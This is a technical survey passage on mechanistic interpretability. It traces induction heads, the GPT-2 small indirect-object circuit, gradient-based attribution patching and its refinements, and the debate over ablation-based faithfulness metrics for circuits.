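A common cause could explain the timing. The models may have learned to combine their layers in that period, which would have produced induction heads and other mechanisms together. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering the attention mechanism so that each position also carried information about the token before it. An induction head needs this information, and a head in an earlier layer normally supplies it, so a one-layer model cannot normally form an induction head. With the change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

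The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from removing attention heads, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without feedforward networks, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The paper had no ablations for its full-scale models, and relied mainly on correlations and a few striking examples. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also attended to matching words across English, French and German. Such examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but they can't show what share of in-context learning the heads account for.

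Olsson and colleagues graded each argument separately for small and large models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong" and causal in the smallest models, but only "medium" and correlational in large ones. Few of the attention papers had separated their claims this carefully by kind of model.

Later experiments have filled in part of the gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models could only guess the next token in artificial sequences, and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence for that task, but artificial sequences with repeated patterns suit induction heads, so the result does not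 show how much they contribute to predicting ordinary text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer mathematically. They found that changes along only three directions in its weight space account for the appearance of an induction head, and that the time it takes to appear grows with the square of the input length.

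### How GPT-2 small finds "Mary"

Wang and colleagues' explanation of the circuit for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" also starts from attention. The name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary", and a plot of their attention weights would look much like the plots Jain and Wallace had warned about. Wang and colleagues cited that warning. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic interpretability papers still use attention patterns as saliency maps, but more often back them with causal tests.

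After finding the name movers, Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards, first to the heads that control where the name movers attend, then to the heads that feed into those. They sorted the heads they found into seven groups.

| Heads | Position | Attend to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat |
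| Induction | second "John" | "went" | send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

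The S-inhibition heads could turn attention away from "John" by passing on either the name itself or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested these separately, using sentences that changed one and kept the other. Both had an effect, but position mattered more. They then patched the duplicate token and induction heads, which supply the signal, and compared the results with patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching in outputs from sentences with altered positions reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as the direct patch, compared with less than 8% for sentences with different names in the same positions. These earlier heads seem to send a pointer to a position in the sentence rather than the name.

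At the second "John", an induction head of the kind Olsson and colleagues described would be expected to help predict "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, its output helps rule out a name several words later, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. A test on random tokens can show what a head is able to do without showing what it does in a particular sentence.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Judged by removal alone, these heads would have seemed unimportant. Serrano and Smith had similarly found that removing the most heavily weighted sentence usually left the decision unchanged, and they suggested that the evidence might be spread over the document. Wang and colleagues could investigate further by repeating their path patching with the name movers removed. They identified the eight heads that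 now influenced the output most, only four of which had closely resembled name movers before the removal. They suspect that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which switches off random parts of a network.

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit against numerical criteria and also used it to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a person could have thought of these passages without the circuit.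 They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account did not cover.

### Two answers to "why Mary?"

Suppose a user asks why the model chose "Mary" over "John" in the original sentence. An attribution map might give high scores to "Mary" and to the second "John". The user would then know which words to look at, and a researcher could check the map by replacing the second "John" with another name. The method needs only one gradient calculation and works on any sentence.

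But the map would not show whether the model avoids names it has just seen or identifies John as the giver and predicts that someone else receives the drink. The circuit supports the first explanation and indicates that the model mostly uses the repeated name's position. It also gives a reason to expect errors when "Mary" appears twice, which a map of the original sentence does not, because "Mary" appears there only once.

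The circuit can also miss what matters in a particular sentence. Wang and colleagues built it from averages over sentences that followed 15 templates, and every group of heads in it deals with names. GPT-2 small failed on nearly all of Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sentences about "the keys", and the circuit doesn't explain why the object should matter. An attribution map of one of those failures might at least have highlighted the word "keys".

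A user contesting a single decision may therefore get more from a faithful map than from a circuit. The circuit is more useful for predicting how the model will behave on new sentences, provided they resemble those used to find it. The attention dispute was partly about whether maps are faithful enough even for contesting a single decision.

### Peer review and public posts

The two communities also caught mistakes in different ways, though the difference was smaller than their habits suggest. Jain and Wallace's paper had already passed review at an ACL conference when Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised it in a blog post on Medium. Jain and Wallace took an active part in the online discussion that followed, then posted a revised version that dealt with some of the objections and thanked both critics.

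In this case a public post led to corrections that peer review had not. The post contained an early version of the theoretical argument, and Wiegreffe and Pinter added their experiments in a paper that also went through peer review. They could run those experiments quickly because Jain and Wallace had released good code. Without that code, the discussion might have remained a disagreement about what "explanation" means.

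Olsson and colleagues published their study in Anthropic's own online series, which gave them room for results on each of the 34 models they analysed, interactive displays of attention and a long discussion of rival explanations. They wrote that they wanted to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence even when it is inconclusive. Reviewers often press authors for a cleaner story, but this format let readers see where the evidence was weak.

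Publishing without peer review also left the authors to decide which objections to answer. A reviewer could have asked them to run ablations in larger models or limit their hypothesis to small ones. Peer review also guarantees that someone outside the team reads a paper closely before publication, even if the paper attracts little attention. A post gets such a reading only if a knowledgeable critic with enough spare time takes an interest, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did.

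## How did gradient attribution return as a way to find circuits?

The Circuits researchers had set their work apart from saliency maps, many of which visualize gradients. But in 2023 the mechanistic interpretability community began using gradients to decide which parts of a language model belong in a circuit.

Gradient attribution returned mainly because it is faster than activation patching, which needs a separate run of the model for every activation a researcher wants to test. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small. Larger models have more connections and take longer to run.

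### Estimating a patch from its slope

In his 2023 post *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating all the patches at once. He started the project at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to the team there, including Chris Olah.

Take an activation a, such as the output of one head, and a measure m of the model's output, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The clean run uses the original sentence, and the corrupted run uses a similar sentence with a different answer. Activation patching puts the corrupted value of a into the clean run and records the change in m. If m changes roughly in a straight line between the two values, the slope at the starting point is enough to predict the result. This is a first-order Taylor approximation:

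m(a_corrupted) − m(a_clean) ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is measured in the clean run. An activation is usually a vector, so the formula multiplies the change in each number by that number's gradient and adds the products. Suppose a head outputs (1.0, 0.5) on the clean sentence and (0.2, 0.9) on the corrupted one, and the gradients are 2 and −1. The estimate is (−0.8 × 2) + (0.4 × −1) = −2.0, so patching this head should lower the logit difference by about 2.

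To apply the formula, a researcher runs the model once on each sentence and then makes one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how the output depends on every number in the network. This pass gives the gradients for all the activations. For GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small, Nanda estimates that the method is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt. It is also easy to program, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the score in a single line of code.

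Nanda mostly worked in the other direction, copying clean activations into the corrupted run and taking the gradient there. Most later methods use the direction shown above. The direction wouldn't matter if m were linear, but it often isn't.

### An old formula in a new place

Gradient-times-input is an attribution method that multiplies a token's vector by its gradient. A 2017 version first subtracts the vector of a baseline input. Hanna and colleagues call the formula for this version "essentially identical" to the one for attribution patching, apart from the sign. Attribution patching scores activations further inside the model instead of the vectors that enter it.

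NLP researchers had already applied the formula inside the network. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig wanted to know how many of a transformer's attention heads they could delete without harming it. To rank the heads, they multiplied each head's output by the gradient of the model's prediction error and took the absolute value. The Taylor formula gives the same score when a_corrupted is zero, so they were estimating the effect of zeroing each head. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) groups their score with a later form of attribution patching, as ways to approximate contributions with gradients.

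The mechanistic interpretability community did add a stricter way to use the scores. An attribution patching score predicts the result of a specific experiment, which a researcher can then run on the highest-scoring components. Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests, so he worried more about missing an important component than about flagging an unimportant one. A real patch would show that a flagged component was unimportant.

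Researchers can similarly check a saliency map by deleting the highlighted words or pixels, but they have never agreed that deletion reveals their true importance. Researchers who use attribution patching generally accept the result of the real patch as the standard, so they can easily measure errors in the estimate. This doesn't establish whether patching itself measures the right thing.

### Where the slope misleads

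Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan described the best-known failure of gradient scores in 2017. A small function shows the problem:

m(a) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a)

As a rises from 0 to 1, m also rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger a. Suppose a is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching lowers m from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the function is flat at a = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. Attribution patching would assign no effect to an activation responsible for the entire output, a problem researchers call saturation.

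Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight path between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, and (0 − 2) × 0.5 gives the correct answer of −1. In practice, sampling the path at a limited number of points makes the result approximate.

| Method | Gradient used | Estimated change in m |
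|---|---|---|
| Running the patch | none | −1 |
| Gradient at the clean value, a = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value, a = 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, whole path | 0.5 | −1 |

Taking the gradient at the corrupted value, as Nanda did, exaggerates the effect in this example. He considered the exaggeration acceptable because it would at least bring the activation to a researcher's attention.

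In a transformer, saturation often affects attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the positions the head can attend to, and a softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights between 0 and 1. When one weight is close to 1, a slight change to the query hardly alters it, but replacing the query may shift the head's attention to another position.

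Nanda compared his estimates with real patches on the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of heads, for queries and keys, and for most whole layers, but badly for the residual stream and the first feedforward network. He had expected the estimates to be almost perfect for the residual stream near the end of the model, since little computation remains after that point.

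Nanda traced much of the problem to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Making the residual stream vector longer without changing its direction has no effect after rescaling, so the gradient along the vector is zero. This hardly matters when patching a single head, which supplies only a small part of the residual stream, but it matters more when patching the whole stream, which can change a large part of it at once. Nanda suggested treating the scaling factor as a constant when computing gradients, which would be reasonable as long as the model does not use the rescaling to compute anything.

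The backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers are missing, produced a different kind of error. They adjust their attention so that the effects of a full patch largely cancel out, but the gradient still marks them as important. Nanda half-seriously counted this as an advantage of the method, because a researcher looking for the circuit would want to know about these heads.

### Scoring every connection

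*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to the connections between components, called edges. The resulting method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge and keeps those with the largest scores as the circuit. Its main competitor was ACDC, an algorithm Conmy had developed with other colleagues. ACDC works backwards from the output and tests each edge with a real patch.

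Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks for which people had already found circuits. One was the "Mary" and "John" task. Another asked GPT-2 small to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and the third involved Python documentation in a four-layer model. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuits better on two of the tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the other. ACDC needed far more runs of the model.

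That result is strange because edge attribution patching only approximates the patches that ACDC runs. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patches and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. In the worst cases, the effect grew steeply near the clean value and then leveled off, so the slope at the clean value predicted too large a change.

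A method can rank edges usefully even when it gets the size of their effects wrong, which may explain part of the success. The known circuits may also be a poor standard for judging the method, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits people found are imperfect. They recommend using the fast method to discard most edges before running ACDC on the rest, which worked better on the documentation task than the fast method alone.

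Syed and colleagues also found a case in which the gradient is useless. ACDC's developers had recommended using the KL divergence, which measures how far a patch moves the model's output probabilities from their original values. The divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative. The clean run is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every edge would receive a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using measures such as the logit difference.

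ACDC's developers reported that it outperformed several methods, including the gradient score from NLP that Michel, Levy and Neubig had used for heads. Shortly afterward, another gradient score outperformed ACDC. Syed and colleagues, who list the earlier score as an efficient heuristic, later published their study in the 2024 BlackboxNLP proceedings, so at least this paper reached the community that had used that score.

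### Finding what the gradient misses

In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, advised by Nanda among others, investigated which important components attribution patching overlooks. They point out that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nobody can patch all of them individually, so a component with a misleadingly low score may never be patched.

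They identified two causes of such misses and called their improved method AtP*. One cause is saturated attention. When AtP* estimates the effect of replacing a query or key, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. This is like calculating m(0) in the small function above instead of extending the slope from a = 2. The recalculation adds less computation than two runs of the model.

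The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may oppose each other. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.6, so the total is 0.4. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 8%, the estimated total falls to about 0.03. AtP* repeats the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values. Blocking a layer disturbs the cancellation and makes the component visible, but the method requires one backward pass per layer.

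Kramár and colleagues supported the cancellation account with three neurons in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. These were the worst misses that the second fix corrected. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled, though several indirect effects may have cancelled one another.

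In their main comparison, they counted how many runs each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them with real patches. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain", paired with the same prompt for Beijing and China. Plain attribution patching beat patching components one at a time, in blocks or in random groups, and AtP* improved on it. Both did only slightly worse when the paired prompts were unrelated passages of text.

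Kramár and colleagues did not check whether the estimated effects were the right size or whether the components matched circuits that people had found, but they added a way to estimate what a search has missed. The researcher patches random groups of low-scoring components and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect among them.

### Averaging the gradient

Hanna and colleagues brought integrated gradients into circuit research. They blended the token vectors of the clean and corrupted sentences in five steps, calculated each edge's gradient at every step, and used the average instead of a single gradient. The blended sentences also solve the problem with KL divergence, because the model's output on them differs from its output on the clean sentence, so the gradient is no longer zero.

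They tested circuits from both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For each circuit, they replaced the activations on every edge outside it with corrupted values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On this measure of faithfulness, 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is the corrupted model's. They wanted circuits that scored at least 0.85 with 1% or 2% of the edges.

Integrated gradients improved most on the plain method in subject–verb agreement, a standard NLP test. Given "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The plain method's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. When the method chose only 100 or 200 edges, none remained after the researchers removed the dead ends. The method had missed the connection from the token vectors to the first feedforward network, which the model can hardly do without. Nanda had also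 had trouble with this network.

The improvement was at least 0.2 when the model had to name a capital city's country, and about 0.1 for small circuits on the task with years. On the "Mary" and "John" task, both gradient methods levelled off at around 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from real patches quickly passed 0.8, so saturation was not the only problem.

Hanna and colleagues found that the average gradient agreed more closely than the plain method with real patches about roughly the top 50 edges, though it did not rank all the edges better. A few edges at the top can decide whether a small circuit works. The average gradient's scores had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the real patches on every task, always higher than the plain method's, but its total error was not consistently smaller, so more accurate predictions alone do not explain its success.

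Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed a very similar method at the same time for circuits made of SAE features, but they blended internal activations instead of the token vectors. Yonatan Belinkov belonged to both teams, and Marks's team also included Can Rager, who had helped develop edge attribution patching.

### Passing relevance backwards

A 2015 paper on explaining image classifications pixel by pixel introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods behind the heatmaps that the Circuits researchers wanted to move away from. The method divides the model's output score among the components of the last layer according to their contributions, then divides each share among the components of the layer before, and so on. The rules are designed to keep the total the same from layer to layer.

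*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from this procedure. For transformers, the rules treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. The activation function inside each neuron multiplies the neuron's input by a factor that depends on that input, and the rules treat this factor as constant too. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two runs and one backward pass.

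The comparison used eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and 100 sentence pairs of the "Mary" and "John" type. RelP matched real patches more closely than attribution patching did, mainly for the residual stream and feedforward networks. For the feedforward networks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patches was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement for attention outputs was smaller.

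The first figure looks worse than Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small would suggest, but a few extreme values can sharply lower a correlation, and the first feedforward network may have produced them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP only with plain attribution patching in this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the gain would remain against AtP* or attribution patching with fixed normalisation factors.

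RelP and integrated gradients produced about equally faithful circuits of SAE features for subject–verb agreement in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Integrated gradients used ten steps, while RelP needed only one backward pass. That makes RelP attractive, but the result comes from a very small model.

RelP does not fix every kind of saturation. In the small function, max(0, 1 − a) is switched off at a = 2, so a rule that holds the switch fixed would return 0, just as the gradient does. RelP probably does well in transformers because it removes the distortions from normalisation and attention, neither of which is in the small function. It also needs suitable rules for each kind of model, whereas gradients work on any network without adaptation.

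### Fixing the model around one prompt

In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use gradients to link learned features into a diagram for a single prompt. The method replaces the feedforward networks with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce a feedforward network's output from a few active features. It also fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt.

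With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is linear, so multiplying the first feature's activation by the gradient gives the effect exactly, with no saturation and no need for a corrupted prompt. This is gradient-times-input again, applied to a model that researchers have altered so that the formula is correct. Nanda had suggested freezing attention patterns in 2023, because heads then become linear and attribution patching should work well.

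However, the graph describes the altered model rather than the original. Transcoders reproduce the original networks imperfectly, and a graph with fixed attention weights can't show why a head attended to one word and not another. It would leave out the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers, for example. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested their graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. Michael Hanna's library Circuit-Tracer produces these graphs for openly available models.

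### What is still unstable

A circuit found by any of these methods depends on the prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats circuit discovery as statistical estimation and analyses its variance. This approach suits edge scores because they are averages over a sample of sentences. A circuit keeps perhaps a few hundred of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and a new sample could easily move some edges across the cut-off. Kramár and colleagues saw a related effect when they averaged over many prompts. Their correction for cancellation became less useful because cancellation depended so much on the particular pair of sentences.

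The rule for turning scores into a circuit matters too. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares integrated gradients with EAP-GP, a newer method that takes a different path between the two inputs to reduce the remaining saturation. On the "Mary" and "John" task, the area under the curve of faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.87 and 0.60 for integrated gradients in two versions of a model, and −0.97 and −0.70 for EAP-GP.

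Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces. When the researchers used the same scores but chose edges in a way that kept the circuit connected, the area rose by 0.81 for integrated gradients and by 0.48 for EAP-GP. So a published circuit partly reflects how its edges were selected, which is separate from attribution, and a method designed to fix saturation may still produce worse circuits.

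Most of these methods also need a corrupted sentence that lines up with the clean one token by token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes this requirement for edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients versions. Swapping a name in a sentence is easy, but someone who wants to know why a model wrote a particular paragraph may have no obvious second paragraph to compare it with.

Even a perfect estimate would have the same limits as the patch it approximates. Nanda gives the example of a model that produces an answer if either of two components is active. Corrupting one changes nothing, because the other is enough. If the answer requires both components, corrupting either one removes it. The name movers and their backups behave partly like the case where either component is enough, so a component's score can depend on whether the researcher corrupts a clean run or repairs a corrupted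 one.

### Borrowed, or worked out again?

Nanda seems to have reached the formula by a separate route. He derived it by asking how to do activation patching with less compute, and presented the result as a new technique. He knew the older literature and called integrated gradients his favourite method of its kind, but said he had found no work that used such methods to approximate patches. He also credited *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article led by Olah that applied attribution to activations inside image networks. The Circuits researchers had objected to stopping at a map of the input, and some of them had used gradients inside the network before the Circuits series began.

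Kramár and colleagues credit earlier work on pruning, including the study by Michel, Levy and Neubig, with similar formulas, but they cite neither integrated gradients nor layer-wise relevance propagation. They diagnosed saturation from the structure of attention and designed their own repair, seven years after Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had described the general problem. Nanda was a co-author, so the omission was probably not due to ignorance, and their repair uses details of the transformer that a general method does not. Still, readers who started from their paper would not have learned that another field had studied the same failure.

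Hanna and colleagues, by contrast, noticed that edge attribution patching had the form of an input attribution method, looked up the problems researchers had found with that method, and adopted the fix, integrated gradients. This fix had been available for as long as attribution patching had existed. If the resemblance had led someone to try it in 2023, the field might have avoided a year of circuits with the fault that subject–verb agreement exposed.

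The clearest case of the same idea appearing twice is the treatment of normalisation. In 2022, Ameen Ali, Oliver Eberle and colleagues published relevance rules for transformers that held both attention weights and normalisation factors constant. Nanda suggested the same treatment of normalisation the following year, and his related work section does not mention relevance propagation. RelP, which Eberle and Nanda wrote with Rezaei Jafari and colleagues in Berlin, combined the two lines of research. The MATS programme supported part of the work.

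## Do circuit scores share the faults of earlier deletion tests?

Hanna and colleagues judged a circuit by how well it worked with the rest of the model ablated. NLP researchers had scored highlighted words in much the same way, by deleting words and checking whether the prediction changed, and had argued for years about what such a deletion shows.

### Deleting words and deleting heads

Two of the researchers in the attention dispute, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, helped to build a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. For this benchmark, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. A method under test picks out its own passage, called a rationale, and two scores show whether the model relied on it:

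comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the rationale

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with the rationale alone

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both use the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence without it, and a low sufficiency score, because the model stays nearly as confident when given only the rationale. For methods that rank all the words, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn as the rationale and averaged the results.

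On film reviews, rankings based on attention agreed best with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417 compared with 0.259 for a random ranking. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of a text, scored 0.280. But LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention. Attention was therefore more plausible than LIME but less faithful by this measure. LIME may have had an advantage, because both it and the test rely on altering texts.

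For circuits, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. They wrote F for the average logit difference.

- Faithfulness: F should be about the same for the circuit and the full model.
- Completeness: the two should stay close after a researcher removes any set of the circuit's heads from both.
- Minimality: for every head in the circuit, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter.

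Two invented examples show how similar the two sets of definitions are. In the first, a review calls a film "dull and tedious", and an explanation highlights only "dull". In the second, a language model contains two similar groups of heads, either of which can find the right name, and a researcher has discovered only one of them.

| What remains | Probability of "negative" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
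| Everything | 0.90 | 4.0 |
| Only the chosen part | 0.88 | 3.8 |
| Everything except the chosen part | 0.86 | 3.8 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |

Both explanations score very well when the researcher keeps only the chosen part. Sufficiency is 0.02, and the circuit recovers 95% of the logit difference. Deletion shows that both explanations leave something out. Comprehensiveness is only 0.04, because the model can still get the answer from "tedious". In the completeness test, removing the first group leaves a logit difference of 3.8 in the model but none in the circuit. Comprehensiveness corresponds to the case of the completeness test in which the researcher removes the whole circuit.

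Wang and colleagues' circuit for "Mary" and "John" came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so it recovered 87%. The circuit appeared complete when they removed random sets of heads or one whole group at a time. But when they searched head by head for the most damaging sets, they found some whose removal made the circuit and model differ by up to 3.09. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete circuit.

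### Texts the model has never seen

If someone deletes "dull" from a sentence, the remaining text may be unlike anything in the training data. A changed prediction could then come from the lost information or from the oddness of the text. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by removing the inputs that a method ranked highest, training a new model on what was left and measuring how far accuracy fell.

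The new model is no longer the one that needed explaining. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also thought the original worry needed a better argument. They pointed out that for a single trained model, the cause of the change is clear, because someone replaced the words. They saw a different problem: a model's response to unfamiliar text depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They therefore included texts with random deletions in the training data, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets.

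*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in scores obtained by retraining. The paper appeared at the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in Seoul and describes input attribution as a foundation of mechanistic interpretability.

### What to put in place of an activation

A researcher who deletes an activation inside a model must put another value in its place. Suppose an attention head outputs two numbers, the first signalling that a name comes next and the second favouring "Mary" over "John". On the original sentence it outputs (10, 2). The three common kinds of ablation would replace this output as follows.

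| Ablation | New value | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | (0, 0) | removes both signals |
| Mean | average over many three-name sentences | (10, 0) | removes only the preference for "Mary" |
| Resampling | output on one other sentence | (10, −1) | replaces the preference with that sentence's |

Zero ablation is the most like deleting a word, because later layers may never have received a zero from this head. An average is usually less disruptive, though the head may never produce that value. Activation patching is also called resampling when researchers use it to remove information. It uses a value the head did produce, but brings in information from the other sentence.

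That information can matter a great deal. An earlier study examined how a 2.8-billion-parameter model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) ablated that whole model with averages, and it chose the right sport about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they instead used activations from an athlete in a different sport, it was never right.

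Researchers must also choose how to corrupt the comparison sentence. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two methods on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One adds random noise to the vectors of the landmark's name, and the other replaces the name with "The Colosseum". They then restored activations from the clean run to see which brought back "Paris".

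An influential earlier study had used noise and concluded that the model recalls such facts in its early and middle feedforward networks. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise again produced a clear peak around layer 16, but replacing names produced a barely visible one. Across several versions of the test, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda did not call the earlier result an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak.

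On the "Mary" and "John" task, a head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When the measure was the probability of the right name, name replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers. Noise detected two S-inhibition heads and no name movers. It also marked an early duplicate token head as harmful, although that head helps on ordinary sentences. The head's usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared under noise.

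The noise seems to have broken the mechanism it was supposed to reveal, which is what critics of word deletion had feared. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing names with other names, because the corrupted sentence is then as ordinary as the original. They also prefer the logit difference to probability, which can miss heads that make the right answer less likely.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues listed six choices behind any circuit score. A researcher decides how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths, what values to insert, and at which words to insert them. The researcher also decides whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

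They then scored the "Mary" and "John" circuit again. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads at particular words with averages. Ablating connections instead matches the circuit's description best, but it raised the median score well above 100%. Scores were generally lower when they used resampled values instead of averages, or ablated at every word instead of particular ones. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John".

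A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs add up to 5, so the circuit recovers 100% by Wang and colleagues' method, which averages first and then divides, even though the circuit doesn't match the full model on either sentence. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, with an average of 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found such mismatches in the real circuit, where scores on individual sentences varied widely and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores arise easily when the full model's difference is close to zero.

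To test whether there is a true circuit that a better experiment could reveal, Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known code instead of trained. One takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". In this model, the connection from the input to an attention head matters only because it carries positional information, which is the same for every string.

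Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection must belong to the circuit, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit works without the connection. Each answer is correct for its own kind of ablation. The developers of ACDC had used resampling to search for circuits but checked the results against the zero-ablation answer, and none of the three algorithms they compared matched it perfectly. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling answer and adapted all three algorithms to work on connections, each one, including the old gradient score from NLP, recovered the circuit perfectly on the two compiled models they tried. The earlier errors on these models were therefore weak evidence about which algorithm was better.

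Choosing an ablation thus partly means choosing which question to study. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever leads GPT-2 to predict that a name comes next. Mean ablation over three-name sentences suits a researcher who takes that prediction for granted and wants to know how the model picks the name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to remove one arbitrary choice by inserting the constant that least harms the model's average performance. The remaining damage should then reflect lost information more than a badly chosen constant. Researchers still have to choose the texts over which performance is averaged.

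### A common benchmark

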